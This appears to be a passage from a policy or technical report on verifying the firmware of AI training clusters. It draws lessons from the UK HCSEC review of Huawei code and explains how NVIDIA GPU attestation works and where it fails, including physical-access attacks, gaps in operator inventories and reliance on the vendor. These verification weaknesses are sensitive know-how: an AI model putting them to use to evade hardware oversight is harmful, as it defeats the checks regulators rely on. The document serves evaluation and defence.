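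The Board wrote in 2019 that a modern engineering process would normally provide this kind of traceability as a side effect. In *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Gilmore (2020) described the security problems HCSEC was finding as typical of the whole industry rather than particular to Huawei. He also discussed the Board's complaint about reproducible binaries.

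The Board's standard combines two requirements, and companies meet the second less often. A competent company should know which source files, tools and settings went into each release, and Huawei often did not. Making a build that an outsider can repeat to get a matching file is much harder. Debian, a widely used version of Linux whose source code is entirely public, began a systematic effort to make its builds repeatable in 2013 and had still not finished when the Board published its 2019 report. HCSEC examined only Huawei, so its record doesn't show how other telecoms suppliers would have done in the same test. An evaluator of AI hardware should probably not assume that suppliers' builds will be repeatable when it first asks.

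### Rebuilding the firmware of an AI server

Outsiders today cannot match source code to most of the firmware in a training cluster, because the vendors publish only the binaries. This is generally true of power supplies, solid-state drives, network cards and accelerators. NVIDIA published the source code of its Linux GPU driver in 2022, but that driver runs on the server's main processor, and the firmware that runs on the GPU remained a closed binary. Boot firmware is often partly public, because many vendors start from EDK II, a public code base, and add their own closed code and binaries from the processor's maker.

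The BMC is more promising. OpenBMC, an open-source project hosted by the Linux Foundation, produces a complete Linux-based system for these controllers. Its build system comes from another open project, Yocto, and already handles several of the steps that Huawei failed at. It records the exact version of each component, compiles its own copy of the main tools, and keeps the build of each component separate from the others. Yocto's developers also test their core packages by building them twice and comparing the results.

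But an evaluator can't necessarily rebuild a product's firmware just because it is based on OpenBMC. Server makers usually add code for their own boards. The licence on most of OpenBMC's own code lets them keep these additions private, although the licences of some other parts, including the Linux kernel, require them to offer the source to their customers. NVIDIA has published a version of OpenBMC adapted to its hardware. To verify a particular server, an evaluator would still need every private addition and would need to know which revision of the code the vendor used for the installed release. It would also have to exclude the vendor's signature when comparing the files.

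Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022, and the project publishes both the circuit design and the firmware. An outsider can compile that firmware and compare it with a vendor's release. However, the first code that Caliptra runs is fixed in the silicon during manufacture, and compiling the published source cannot show what a factory put there. Caliptra is also only one block within a larger chip, so even if that block is verified, the rest of an accelerator could still run closed firmware.

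OpenPRoT, a newer project, applies the same approach to the separate chip on a server's circuit board that checks the firmware of other components. It aims to give the makers of these chips common, open firmware so that each company does not have to write its own in private. As with OpenBMC, an outsider could verify a product only if its maker published everything it had added.

These three projects cover BMCs and roots of trust, the components where a match matters most. For other components, an evaluator would need the complete source code and a working copy of the build environment, which HCSEC eventually obtained from Huawei. For a DGX B200 server, the evaluator would need them from NVIDIA and at least some of the eight other companies in the firmware inventory. Buyers would be wise to make this access a condition of purchase, because HCSEC had been open for six years before Huawei promised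 to provide it in full.

An evaluator has to match each firmware release to its source only once, however many devices run it, and can then check the devices by comparing hashes. A cluster with 800,000 firmware items might therefore need only a few dozen matched builds if all its racks were alike and up to date. Each additional hardware variant or supplier update would add to that number.

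## Reviewing the code: what the Huawei evaluations found and could not show

For most Huawei products, HCSEC could not prove that the code its staff read was the code in British networks. It could still judge the quality of the code it read, and the results helped keep the Oversight Board's verdict at "limited assurance" in 2019 and 2020.

The HCSEC Oversight Board had two main reasons for first using that phrase in July 2018. One was the missing link between source code and binary. The other was outside software, including an operating system, that would lose its maker's support while Huawei's products still depended on it. Neither reason concerned how well Huawei's programmers wrote code. Detailed figures on code quality followed in March 2019.

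"Limited assurance" described how well Britain could manage the risk from Huawei's equipment, not how sound the equipment was. The NCSC told the HCSEC Oversight Board in 2019 that even limited assurance was possible only because people in the UK understood the defects fairly well, thanks largely to HCSEC. With that knowledge, the NCSC could tell Huawei what to repair and how, as a last resort. It had no such knowledge of products that HCSEC had not examined. Huawei's product groups also worked differently from one another, so the NCSC could not assume that findings about one product would apply to another.

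### Two versions of a base station

The Board met at Huawei's Shanghai offices in June 2018, and the NCSC used an extra day there to look at the company's live development systems. Huawei first presented how it was supposed to manage software components. The NCSC then picked one component, OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use to encrypt their connections, and asked for specific searches of Huawei's development database. The searches showed that Huawei let its products use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known vulnerabilities. They were better evidence than the presentation because the NCSC chose the component and Huawei presumably had little time to prepare.

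At the same meeting, the Board asked HCSEC to compare two versions of the software for Huawei's LTE eNodeB, the 4G base station that connects phones to an operator's network. Huawei had been improving its development process and planned to have the improvements in general use by about the time it finished the later version. The NCSC hoped the later version would show broad and consistent improvement, though it did not expect flawless code.

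HCSEC did find some improvement. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL from 4 different releases, and 304 partial copies from 14 releases. The later version had 6 full copies and 17 partial ones. But it still had small fragments of 10 releases scattered through the code, along with OpenSSL files that Huawei's programmers had modified.

Duplicate copies matter because engineers have to find and fix every one whenever someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL. Huawei's engineers seem to have missed some. Although Huawei had removed more than 90% of the copies, the later version still appeared to contain code vulnerable to 10 published flaws, a few dating back to 2006.

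HCSEC also examined the binary on one of the base station's public-facing circuit boards, which handles messages from untrusted sources. Staff counted the binary's direct calls to three families of standard functions. Each family has safe and unsafe versions, and only the safe ones check that data will fit in the memory set aside for it.

| Function family | What it does | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
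|---|---|---|---|---|
| memcpy-like | Copies a block of data | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| strcpy-like | Copies a piece of text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| sprintf-like | Assembles text from several parts | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

If an unsafe memcpy-like function copies too much data, it overwrites whatever is next in memory, which may let an attacker crash the board or take control of it. Unsafe strcpy-like functions copy until they reach the end of the text, so whoever supplies the text can decide how much memory is overwritten. Unsafe sprintf-like functions can also overwrite memory if the text they assemble is longer than the programmer expected.

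These percentages are better evidence of how well Huawei followed its own coding rules than of how many vulnerabilities the product had. An unsafe call does no harm if the programmer has already checked the length of the data, and HCSEC found that programmers often used the safe functions incorrectly too. But Huawei prohibited the unsafe functions, and its secure coding standard had been mandatory since 2013, yet this one board still had roughly 1,200 direct calls to unsafe functions. Its operating system also lacked the defences that might have limited the damage.

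Some of the source code was misleading. Programmers had written definitions that made the compiler replace a safe function with an unsafe one, so a reviewer reading the code would see only the safe name. Other definitions kept the safe function but gave it the wrong buffer size, so its check would always pass. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some programmers were deliberately hiding poor code instead of fixing it. The substitutions did not distort HCSEC's count, because its staff had counted calls in the binary. Programmers had also inappropriately silenced warnings from automated tools that scan code for errors, so an evaluator should be cautious when a supplier offers a clean scan as evidence.

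### Hundreds of flaws and a faulty repair

HCSEC told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in the products it examined in 2018. Many could have had a high impact, and many were basic, such as default passwords, weak cryptography, and messages that could crash the equipment. Some serious flaws it had reported in earlier versions remained in newer ones. The NCSC noted that most operators had designed their networks to keep attackers away from equipment the public did not need to reach, which made the flaws harder to exploit.

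The number of issues rose significantly in 2019. The NCSC told the HCSEC Oversight Board that this was because HCSEC had become more effective and had analysed some especially poorly written components. It did not think Huawei's products had become worse. The explanation is plausible, but it means the yearly count depends on the evaluator's tools and choice of products as well as on the quality of the code, so a change in the count is weak evidence by itself that the code has become better or worse.

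The Board did not identify the nationally significant vulnerability whose details HCSEC temporarily withheld from Huawei in 2019. It did describe a set of critical vulnerabilities that HCSEC found that year in Huawei's fixed access products, which connect homes and businesses to the network over physical lines. The two cases may or may not be the same. The fixed access flaws were in particularly poor code that processes messages from users, and the old operating system beneath it had no modern defences. Operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action" to manage the risk.

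Huawei patched the flaws within the agreed time, but its engineers added a command that turned off the product's defence-in-depth checks, which limit the damage when another defence fails. The HCSEC Oversight Board described this as "a complete lack of security awareness". The NCSC had also told Huawei to rewrite the faulty code completely, but Huawei had updated only part of it, though a large part. By the end of 2020, according to the Board, Huawei had fixed all these vulnerabilities and HCSEC had re-examined the rewritten code.

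### Huawei's $2 billion programme

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering. In November 2018 its directors approved a company-wide transformation of its software development, which Huawei said had an initial budget of $2 billion. In a letter to MPs, Ryan Ding, a Huawei executive and the Oversight Board's deputy chair, compared the programme to "replacing components on a high speed train in motion" and said that tangible results would take at least three to five years (The Register, 2019).

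In June 2019, John Suffolk, Huawei's global cyber security officer, explained the clutter in the code to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2019). He said that some customers keep equipment for 10 or 15 years, so Huawei maintained old code that would still run on it. He said the company was also cautious about changes because a mistake could bring down networks around the world. This may well explain why Huawei had so many versions of the same components, but not why programmers disguised unsafe functions as safe ones.

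In September 2018 the Board asked Huawei for a plan covering only the eNodeB base station. In its response, Huawei acknowledged the problems but mostly analysed the base station's functions and described its own existing processes. The NCSC and the operators gave Huawei another four weeks but saw no substantive progress. The Board described the $2 billion as "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". Suffolk told the MPs that the first upgraded products were already at HCSEC for evaluation. In answer to a question from the committee's chair, he said that Huawei had both communicated badly and made too little progress.

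HCSEC examined the eNodeB again in 2019, along with another product, the MA5800. It found that Huawei had fixed specific faults from earlier reports and improved on some measures. The 5G products were also slightly better than the 4G ones. But HCSEC found significant vulnerabilities in a product that had already gone through the transformation programme, and the NCSC still had not seen a credible plan or a reasonable allocation of the money. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reported the NCSC's view that Huawei had shown it could improve a product, but that this was little evidence about the long term.

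In its June 2021 assessment, the Board saw "no overall improvement" towards the quality that the NCSC expected, even though Huawei had effectively fixed every vulnerability that HCSEC reported during 2020. This can happen when a company fixes whatever its evaluator points out but keeps writing code in the same way. A review of this kind improves the code that the evaluator has time to examine, but may do little for the rest. The 2021 judgement rests on less evidence than the earlier ones because HCSEC completed fewer evaluations during the pandemic and wrote only one report on software quality.

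### Carelessness or sabotage?

The NCSC said in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Its technical director, Ian Levy, called them "just poor engineering" in a television interview, according to Silicon UK's *NCSC Expert Calls Huawei Security ‘Very, Very Shoddy’*. The Board did not publish the NCSC's full reasoning, but the pattern of defects fits this view. A saboteur would more likely want a few weaknesses that nobody noticed, but HCSEC found hundreds of basic errors across many products, which embarrassed Huawei and threatened its sales.

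That reasoning applies to the defects as a group and cannot show that any particular one was accidental. Andrew Martin, a professor of systems security at Oxford, told MPs at the June 2019 hearing that anyone designing a backdoor would begin by making it look like a mistake. He said that if the designer was even "halfway competent", there would be no way to tell the backdoor from a mistake.

Poor code makes this much worse. In a carefully written program, a single unsafe call in code that handles outside messages would stand out, and a reviewer could ask who wrote it and why. On the eNodeB's public-facing board, it would have been one of roughly 1,200 such calls. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace each binary to its source code and the people who wrote it, which would have helped an investigator, but Huawei's version control was too poor for that.

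The faulty repair of 2019 shows how hard it can be to tell a deliberate flaw from a careless one. A hidden command that disables a product's protections is close to what many people imagine a "backdoor" to be. The NCSC believed that the command resulted from Huawei's poor repair process. This is probably right, since Huawei's engineers knew that HCSEC would inspect this repair. But the judgement relies on what the NCSC knew about Huawei's habits, and a company known for careless engineering can always offer an innocent explanation.

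As far as the public record shows, HCSEC never reported finding a backdoor. A simple calculation shows why this is only weak evidence that Huawei's equipment had none. Suppose that, before a review, the evaluator thinks there is a probability *p* that a product contains a planted flaw, and that the review would expose such a flaw with probability *d*. If the review exposes nothing, the probability that the product contains one falls to

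*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

For example, if *p* is 10% and *d* is 20%, a clean review lowers the probability only to about 8%. If *d* is 90%, the probability falls to about 1%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published an estimate of *d* for HCSEC. But to expose a planted flaw, the staff have to both find it and recognise that somebody planted it. If Martin is right, a competent saboteur can make the second nearly impossible, and *d* will be close to zero however thorough the review is.

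An evaluator can get a backdoor removed without recognising it as one. If HCSEC reported a planted flaw as an ordinary error and Huawei fixed it, the backdoor would be gone. This seems to be the best reason to review a distrusted supplier's code. But review helps only with flaws the evaluator finds, and a determined supplier could plant another in the next release.

The code was so poor that a hostile state might be able to attack through its existing flaws without planting anything. Martin told the MPs that the people who design and build a system are always much better placed to know where its weaknesses are, and the NCSC warned that a range of actors could exploit the flaws HCSEC had found. A finding of "no state interference" therefore leaves open whether a state could attack through the same equipment.

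The British government judged Huawei's trustworthiness on more than HCSEC's findings. In its advice on high-risk suppliers, the NCSC (2020) listed low engineering quality as one of at least five reasons for classing Huawei as high-risk. Others did not depend on the quality of the code: Huawei's large share of the British market, a Chinese law under which the state could order the company to harm British interests, and the NCSC's assessment that the Chinese state had carried out cyber attacks on the UK.

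### Did the model work?

The NCSC wrote in 2019 and 2020 that the discovery of these problems showed the model "working properly". This claim has some merit, because operators learned about serious weaknesses in time to protect themselves, and the NCSC knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities in the UK. Martin defended HCSEC on similar grounds. He said that no one can prove that a product has no vulnerabilities, but that a review is still useful if people learn from it how much assurance they should have, even if the answer is none.

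Under the NCSC's argument, almost no finding could count against the arrangement, because many flaws would show that the evaluators are good and few would show that the products are good. A fairer test is whether the risk fell. The record on that is mixed, because Huawei fixed many individual flaws but the Board's level of assurance stayed the same from 2018 to 2020. The NCSC also said in 2018 that the model depended on Huawei following good industry practice in security and engineering, and a year later the Board reported that Huawei did not meet this basic expectation.

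HCSEC could show that Huawei's code was bad, but its record also offers no comparison with Huawei's competitors, so buyers cannot use it to judge whether the alternatives are better. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought that other manufacturers probably had the same defects, Fortune (2019) reported, but said this was not really the point because they were not attempting what Britain and Huawei were. Britain was relying on inspection to make a distrusted supplier acceptable, which arguably requires better code than a trusted supplier needs. Huawei asked for regulators to hold every supplier to an equally robust benchmark, a request that was reasonable, though it also served Huawei's interests.

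### What AI changes for a small team

HCSEC had far more code than its staff could read. Stephen Metcalfe, one of the MPs at the 2019 hearing, said the current system had hundreds of millions of lines. That is several million lines for each of the 38 staff Martin mentioned. The centre depended on automated tools to scan all of it, and the Board wrote that the centre's analysts could not have worked effectively without them.

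AI systems have since become very good at this kind of work. In August 2025 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, finished a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The organisers knew where they had planted flaws, so they could measure how many of those the systems missed. HCSEC's published record contains no comparable figure.

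In January 2026 OpenSSL's developers fixed 12 vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. Some had been in the code for more than 20 years, even though OpenSSL is public and experts have examined it heavily. This is another reason not to conclude too much from a human review that finds nothing. In April Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. AI companies have since released stronger models.

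Anthropic also reported that the model could reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program. Using both the reconstruction and the original binary, the model found vulnerabilities in closed-source software, including smartphone firmware. Vendors supply most of the firmware in a training cluster only as binaries, so this method could let an evaluator begin a review without the supplier's source code. The evaluator would also be examining the program that the device runs, so it would matter less if the supplier delivered incomplete source code or disguised an unsafe function. However, the reconstruction can contain errors, so the evaluator has to check each finding against the binary. The evaluator also needs a readable copy of the firmware, which some vendors encrypt.

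A small team with these tools could probably examine much more code than HCSEC did and find a larger share of the flaws in it. That would improve the first step in the calculation above, finding a planted flaw. It would not improve the second, recognizing the flaw as deliberate, because an AI system has no obvious way to tell a deliberate mistake from an accidental one if the two look identical. The team would also have many more findings to confirm and rank, and the supplier would have more to fix. HCSEC was already changing its procedures in 2019 to spend less time on low-impact issues. Delays in repair would also be more dangerous, because attackers can use similar tools on the same binaries.

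Confidentiality is another difficulty. HCSEC's staff could do their core work only inside a secure building, and a supplier that shows its code there is unlikely to let the evaluator send it to an AI company's servers, so the evaluator would need to run a capable model on its own machines. The training cluster's operator might also be the developer of the best available model, in which case the evaluator would be relying on a tool made by the company it was assessing.

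## Checking firmware by attestation

After an evaluator reviews a firmware release and records its hash, it still has to find out which machines run that release. It can't rely on the version number a device displays, because the malware that Amnpardaz found in HP servers displayed a false one. Removing hundreds of thousands of components from their racks to read their memory directly would be slow and would require the operator to stop training.

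Attestation lets the evaluator check firmware remotely. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes how this works. The maker builds a secret key into each device and issues a certificate for it. The device uses the key to sign statements about its own state, and a verifier, usually a program, checks the certificate, the signature and the statements. The article adds that the verifier must be able to grant or refuse the device something, because logging a failed check doesn't improve security if nobody reads the log. An outside evaluator has this power only if a regulator, customer or treaty makes something depend on its verdict.

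### From start-up to a signed report

A server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs is a good example because outsiders have studied it closely. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and Ohio State University traced how one of these GPUs attests. They had to piece much of this together from patents, talks and experiments.

The process begins when the GPU starts and runs its first code from read-only memory. This code is part of the root of trust, and nobody can change it after manufacture. Before the GPU runs the next piece of firmware, the code already running checks NVIDIA's signature on it and calculates its hash, called a measurement. Trusted code records this measurement before the new firmware runs, so altered firmware can't hide it.

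The GPU also contains a secret that NVIDIA burned into tiny fuses on the chip. It combines this secret with the firmware measurements to produce the key that will sign its reports. The same idea is the basis of a standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). TianoCore's *Looking Forward*, a guide from the community that maintains the EDK II boot firmware, describes DICE as a design for small devices that lack a full security chip. In simplified form, each layer of firmware receives a secret

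*s*ₙ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₙ, *h*ₙ₊₁),

where *s*ₙ is the previous layer's secret, *h*ₙ₊₁ is the hash of the next layer's code, and *f* is a function that nobody can practically reverse. If someone changes the code, its hash changes, so the altered layer gets a different secret and a different signing key. It can't recover the earlier secret because *f* works in only one direction.

Next, the verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a fresh random number that the GPU must include in what it signs. Without a nonce, an operator could save a good report, install different firmware and send the old report again. These requests commonly use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard set of messages for requesting certificates and signed measurements from another component.

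The H100's report has 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the GPU's driver and firmware versions. The verifier then makes several checks:

1. It follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
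3. It checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. It downloads the reference integrity manifests for that driver and firmware. These are files in which NVIDIA lists the reference values, the measurements that a GPU with the genuine release should report. NVIDIA signs the manifests, and the verifier checks those signatures too.
5. It compares the measurements with the reference values.

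If any value is wrong, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. Otherwise, the user can start using the GPU.

The H100 provides these reports as part of confidential computing, which encrypts data in use so that whoever runs the host machine can't read or alter it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU can do this only with an Intel or AMD processor that has its own protections for virtual machines. A verifier therefore needs reports from both the processor and the GPU. In the system described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the attestation succeeds.

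### Which parts can attest

Checking the GPUs and main processors would still leave the BMC, the network cards and the switches unchecked. NVIDIA has published the most detail about the switch tray that connects the GPUs in its GB200 rack. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the parts of the tray that attest, and its other documentation covers GPUs and network cards.

| Part | What the report covers | Method |
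|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | GPU firmware, driver microcode, hardware settings and some runtime states | Signed report collected through the GPU driver |
| Switch tray: BMC | BMC firmware | Separate root-of-trust chip, using SPDM |
| Switch tray: programmable logic chip | The chip's configuration file | Separate root-of-trust chip, using SPDM |
| Switch tray: main processor | Boot firmware | Separate root-of-trust chip, using SPDM |
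| Switch tray: main processor | Operating system's bootloaders and some boot settings | Signed quote from a TPM |
| Switch tray: NVSwitch chips | Switch firmware | Separate root-of-trust chip, using SPDM |
| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards, BlueField-3 | Card firmware and some hardware settings | Root of trust inside or outside the chip, using SPDM |

A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. As the main processor starts, its firmware sends each measurement to the TPM, which updates a register according to the rule

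new value = hash(old value followed by measurement).

Software cannot directly write a chosen value into the register, so its final value depends on every measurement and their order. When a verifier asks, the TPM produces a quote, which is a signed statement of the registers and the verifier's nonce. Version 4.0 of NVIDIA's documentation covers two registers, which hold measurements of the core boot firmware, drivers and security settings.

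The BMC collects the SPDM reports and passes them to the outside verifier. A compromised BMC could withhold another component's report but cannot forge it, because only that component's root of trust has the signing key. NVIDIA's command for requesting a report makes the nonce optional, and the BMC generates one if the user doesn't supply it. An evaluator should always supply its own nonce, because otherwise it has to trust the BMC, which it is also checking, to keep the reports fresh.

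The DGX B200's firmware inventory includes power supplies, signal repeaters and solid-state drives, none of which appear in the table. An evaluator would have to get attestation from those parts' own makers (if they offer it), find another way to read the firmware, or list the parts in the certificate as excluded.

### How much depends on NVIDIA

For its networking products, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the company as both the endorser, which vouches for the devices, and the provider of reference values. NVIDIA has the same two roles for GPUs. It creates the manifests when it builds the firmware and drivers, then signs and hosts them.

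NVIDIA also runs a cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), that checks the evidence and returns a signed verdict. NVIDIA calls this option the most secure in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. That may be right for a customer worried about tampering with a verifier that runs on a rented machine, but it is the least independent choice for an evaluator that suspects NVIDIA or an intruder inside NVIDIA.

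Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, provides little independent checking of the GPU. According to Intel (2026), the service checks the Intel processor's report itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS and copies NVIDIA's verdict into its own signed result. If NRAS is unavailable, Trust Authority issues no result for either the processor or the GPU. Intel can also run a local verifier that does the GPU comparison itself, but it still gets the manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, NVIDIA's own local verifier does too. Local verification therefore protects against a mistaken or dishonest verdict from NVIDIA, but not against a false reference value or a certificate that NVIDIA should never have issued.

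NVIDIA collects the IP addresses and unique identities of the GPUs that customers check with its services. A government that agreed to inspections might object to an American company receiving a list of the chips in its data centres. A commercial evaluator would probably also need a licence from NVIDIA, because NVIDIA's *API Documentation* requires one to offer these tools in a paid service. The volume of requests is less of a problem, because a program could send them automatically. Trust Authority accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 requests.

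An evaluator that has rebuilt a firmware release from source could rely less on the reference values by calculating the firmware's hash itself. This would not work for measurements of hardware settings or of proprietary data whose meaning NVIDIA has not published. NVIDIA also decides which measurements verifiers should check. Its manifests for network cards include only measurements that affect the device's security, and it tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. NVIDIA has innocent reasons for this, since some measurements are just serial numbers, but an evaluator could reasonably save the ignored values and look for machines that differ from thousands of supposedly identical ones.

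The certificates are harder to replace. BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, has spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains. Customers can do this only after accepting the card as genuine, so the new certificates help detect a later swap but can't show whether the card was genuine when it was delivered.

All of this assumes that the chip maker and the operator are different companies. The Trusted Computing Group notes that this separation makes collusion less likely, and that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. When they do, the company under evaluation may also certify the devices and publish their reference values. An evaluator would then need other evidence, such as its own copy of the matched source code or a record of the chips from the factory that made them.

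### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report proves that a device with a key that NVIDIA certified loaded firmware that matches NVIDIA's published values. This is strong evidence that the machine runs released firmware, and good evidence that the device is genuine, provided nobody has stolen the key. NVIDIA claims more when it advertises its attestation tools with the phrase "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure". *EnclaveX* (2026), which proposes a system for protecting AI workloads, is appropriately cautious in saying that if all the measurements match, the GPU is "assumed" to be in an expected state.

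An attestation report does not show that the firmware is safe. A BMC with AMI's login flaw would have passed attestation if it ran the genuine release. The Trusted Computing Group similarly writes that a software hash is meaningful only when someone ties it to something real, such as an audit.

Attestation is more useful after somebody discovers a flaw. An evaluator can require a minimum security version and find out within hours which machines still lack the fix. This works even if the old firmware would report a false version number, because the root of trust measures the firmware independently. The exception is a flaw in the root of trust itself. OpenPRoT develops open firmware for root-of-trust chips, and its *Attestation* specification assumes that the chips' first boot code has no vulnerabilities and that nobody can extract the secrets from their fuses. An evaluator cannot confirm either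 assumption from a signed report.

A valid report also does not show that the silicon is unaltered, because the measurements cover code and settings, not circuitry. A factory would burn a valid key into a chip with a hardware trojan as it does into every other chip, and the altered chip would then sign normal reports.

A set of valid reports may also be incomplete. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre designs, starts its attestation procedure by identifying which devices are present. The verifier can check the reports from a single server against a parts list, but the operator usually supplies the list of servers in a data centre. If the operator lists 10,000 servers and leaves out another 1,000, an evaluator can receive a valid report from every listed server without learning about the rest. The evaluator therefore needs an inventory from another source, such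 as the vendor's delivery records or the evaluator's own count of the racks. The reports also don't show whether the GPUs that produced them are the ones training the model.

An attestation report describes firmware mainly as it was when the device loaded it. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU's hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in running firmware may be able to change the device's behavior without changing the measured file. NVIDIA's GPU reports include some runtime states, so they can reveal some of these changes but not all. Repeated checks at unpredictable times would catch an operator that installs different firmware between inspections, but could miss an intruder who doesn't change the measured code.

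### Failures with innocent causes

A failed check also doesn't prove that a GPU has been compromised. For certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA introduced a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changed the hardware measurements, so a healthy GPU could fail attestation with some driver versions. NVIDIA published an advisory explaining that these failures did not indicate a security vulnerability.

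Ordinary maintenance can also cause genuine firmware to fail the check. Components in the GB200 switch tray keep two copies of their firmware. NVIDIA's reference values assume that these match, but the copies can differ briefly during an update. NVIDIA also publishes the reference values for the tray's BMC and its programmable logic chip together, so an operator that updates only one may fail the check even though both run genuine firmware.

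Even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem in a large cluster. Suppose one healthy GPU in 1,000 fails the check, and an operator has tampered with 10 GPUs out of 100,000. If the check catches all 10, the evaluator will see about 110 failures, of which only 9% come from tampering. These figures are invented, because no one, including NVIDIA, seems to have published a false alarm rate. The evaluator would have to investigate each failure, and would need NVIDIA's help to interpret many of the measurements. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong signal could condemn hardware worth millions, so operators would have good reason to resist a rule that they remove all hardware that fails.

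### Studies of a closed system

Gu and colleagues' work is the closest thing to an outside evaluation of NVIDIA's design, and it shows how little an outsider can confirm when most of the system is closed. The researchers could not tell from public sources which of two processors inside the GPU performs the attestation, because an NVIDIA talk named one and the company's patents named the other. They judged that the answer does not affect security, since users have to trust both processors. An earlier account of the work, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), offered "well-reasoned speculations" about components that the experiments could not reach.

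Testing supported some of NVIDIA's claims. The researchers tried to read the whole range of the GPU's control registers from the host machine. The share of fields that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02% in confidential mode. This is good evidence that the GPU blocks most access by the host. However, 1,042 fields still returned such values, and NVIDIA has not published what they all do.

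The team then examined six routes that data and commands take between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. It reported weaknesses in five, ranging from timing differences that might reveal the size of a transfer to control information that travels without protection. The sixth route depends on closed software, so its security is unknown. The team disclosed its findings to NVIDIA. All of these weaknesses affect what happens after the GPU has passed attestation, so a valid attestation report would not have revealed them.

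These tests covered one GPU at a time, because the researchers' machine did not support the protected mode across multiple GPUs. Training uses many GPUs, and the protection of data moving between them depends on the GPU generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper GPUs exchange data over NVLink without encryption, while Blackwell encrypts these links for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection for a whole rack in the newer Vera Rubin NVL72. An evaluator should therefore not apply the results for a single H100 to a current training cluster.

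Vendors and their contractors also examine the processors on which GPU attestation depends. In February 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed flaws in its server processors that internal and third-party audits had found. One flaw let an attacker with high privileges switch on a debugging interface and possibly read or alter data. AMD provided fixes, but a processor that passed attestation in January could have had this flaw.

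### When the operator has physical access

Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access can defeat attestation on current server platforms from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, as SecurityWeek reported.

The processor makers replied that they had never promised to prevent this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its August 2025 white paper puts "basic physical attacks" in scope, including attempts to read data from the connections between chips, and excludes only sophisticated ones. But NVIDIA relies on the Intel or AMD processor to protect the server's main memory, and neither company shares its goal of resisting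 basic physical attacks.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) rejected the vendors' defence, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat these protections are supposed to withstand. The vendors can fairly answer that AMD, for one, had published the exclusion in its technical paper. But many buyers want confidential computing because somebody else has their data on a machine in a distant building. Ordinary customers can hardly be blamed for assuming that it protects against physical attacks, since even specialists such as Gu and colleagues describe the standard threat model as including attackers with physical access to the host.

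The 2025 research changes little for an evaluator concerned about criminals on the internet, who can't physically reach the machines. The operator can, and it could work on a server for weeks without anyone noticing. An evaluator that suspects the operator therefore can't treat a valid attestation report as independent evidence, because the operator may have had the means and time to forge it.

Another difficulty arises when the suspected party is an AI company. For AI labs with dedicated machines, NVIDIA offers a configuration that puts the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary but keeps the lab's own host software and administrators trusted. This suits a lab that rents from a cloud provider it does not fully trust. A regulator checking the lab would instead want the lab's administrators outside the boundary.

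### Proposed remedies

Vendors could extend their protections to physical attacks, and AMD has done so at least once. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that is out of scope because it requires physical access, but AMD released fixes in December 2025 as an additional defence. AMD did this voluntarily and didn't change its official scope, so an evaluator can't count on it doing so again.

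Some companies that sell confidential computing want to show that attackers can't physically reach their servers. Under a scheme called Proof of Cloud, operators check the origin of one another's servers and attest that they are in guarded data centres. Secret Network's *Secret Labs response to TEE.fail DDR5 vulnerability* argues that physical attacks are "effectively impossible" there, because certified cloud providers control and monitor access. Secret Network co-founded the scheme, so it has an interest in the argument. The argument may well be right about outsiders, but the scheme relies on the cloud provider's honesty, so it doesn't help if the provider is the suspect.

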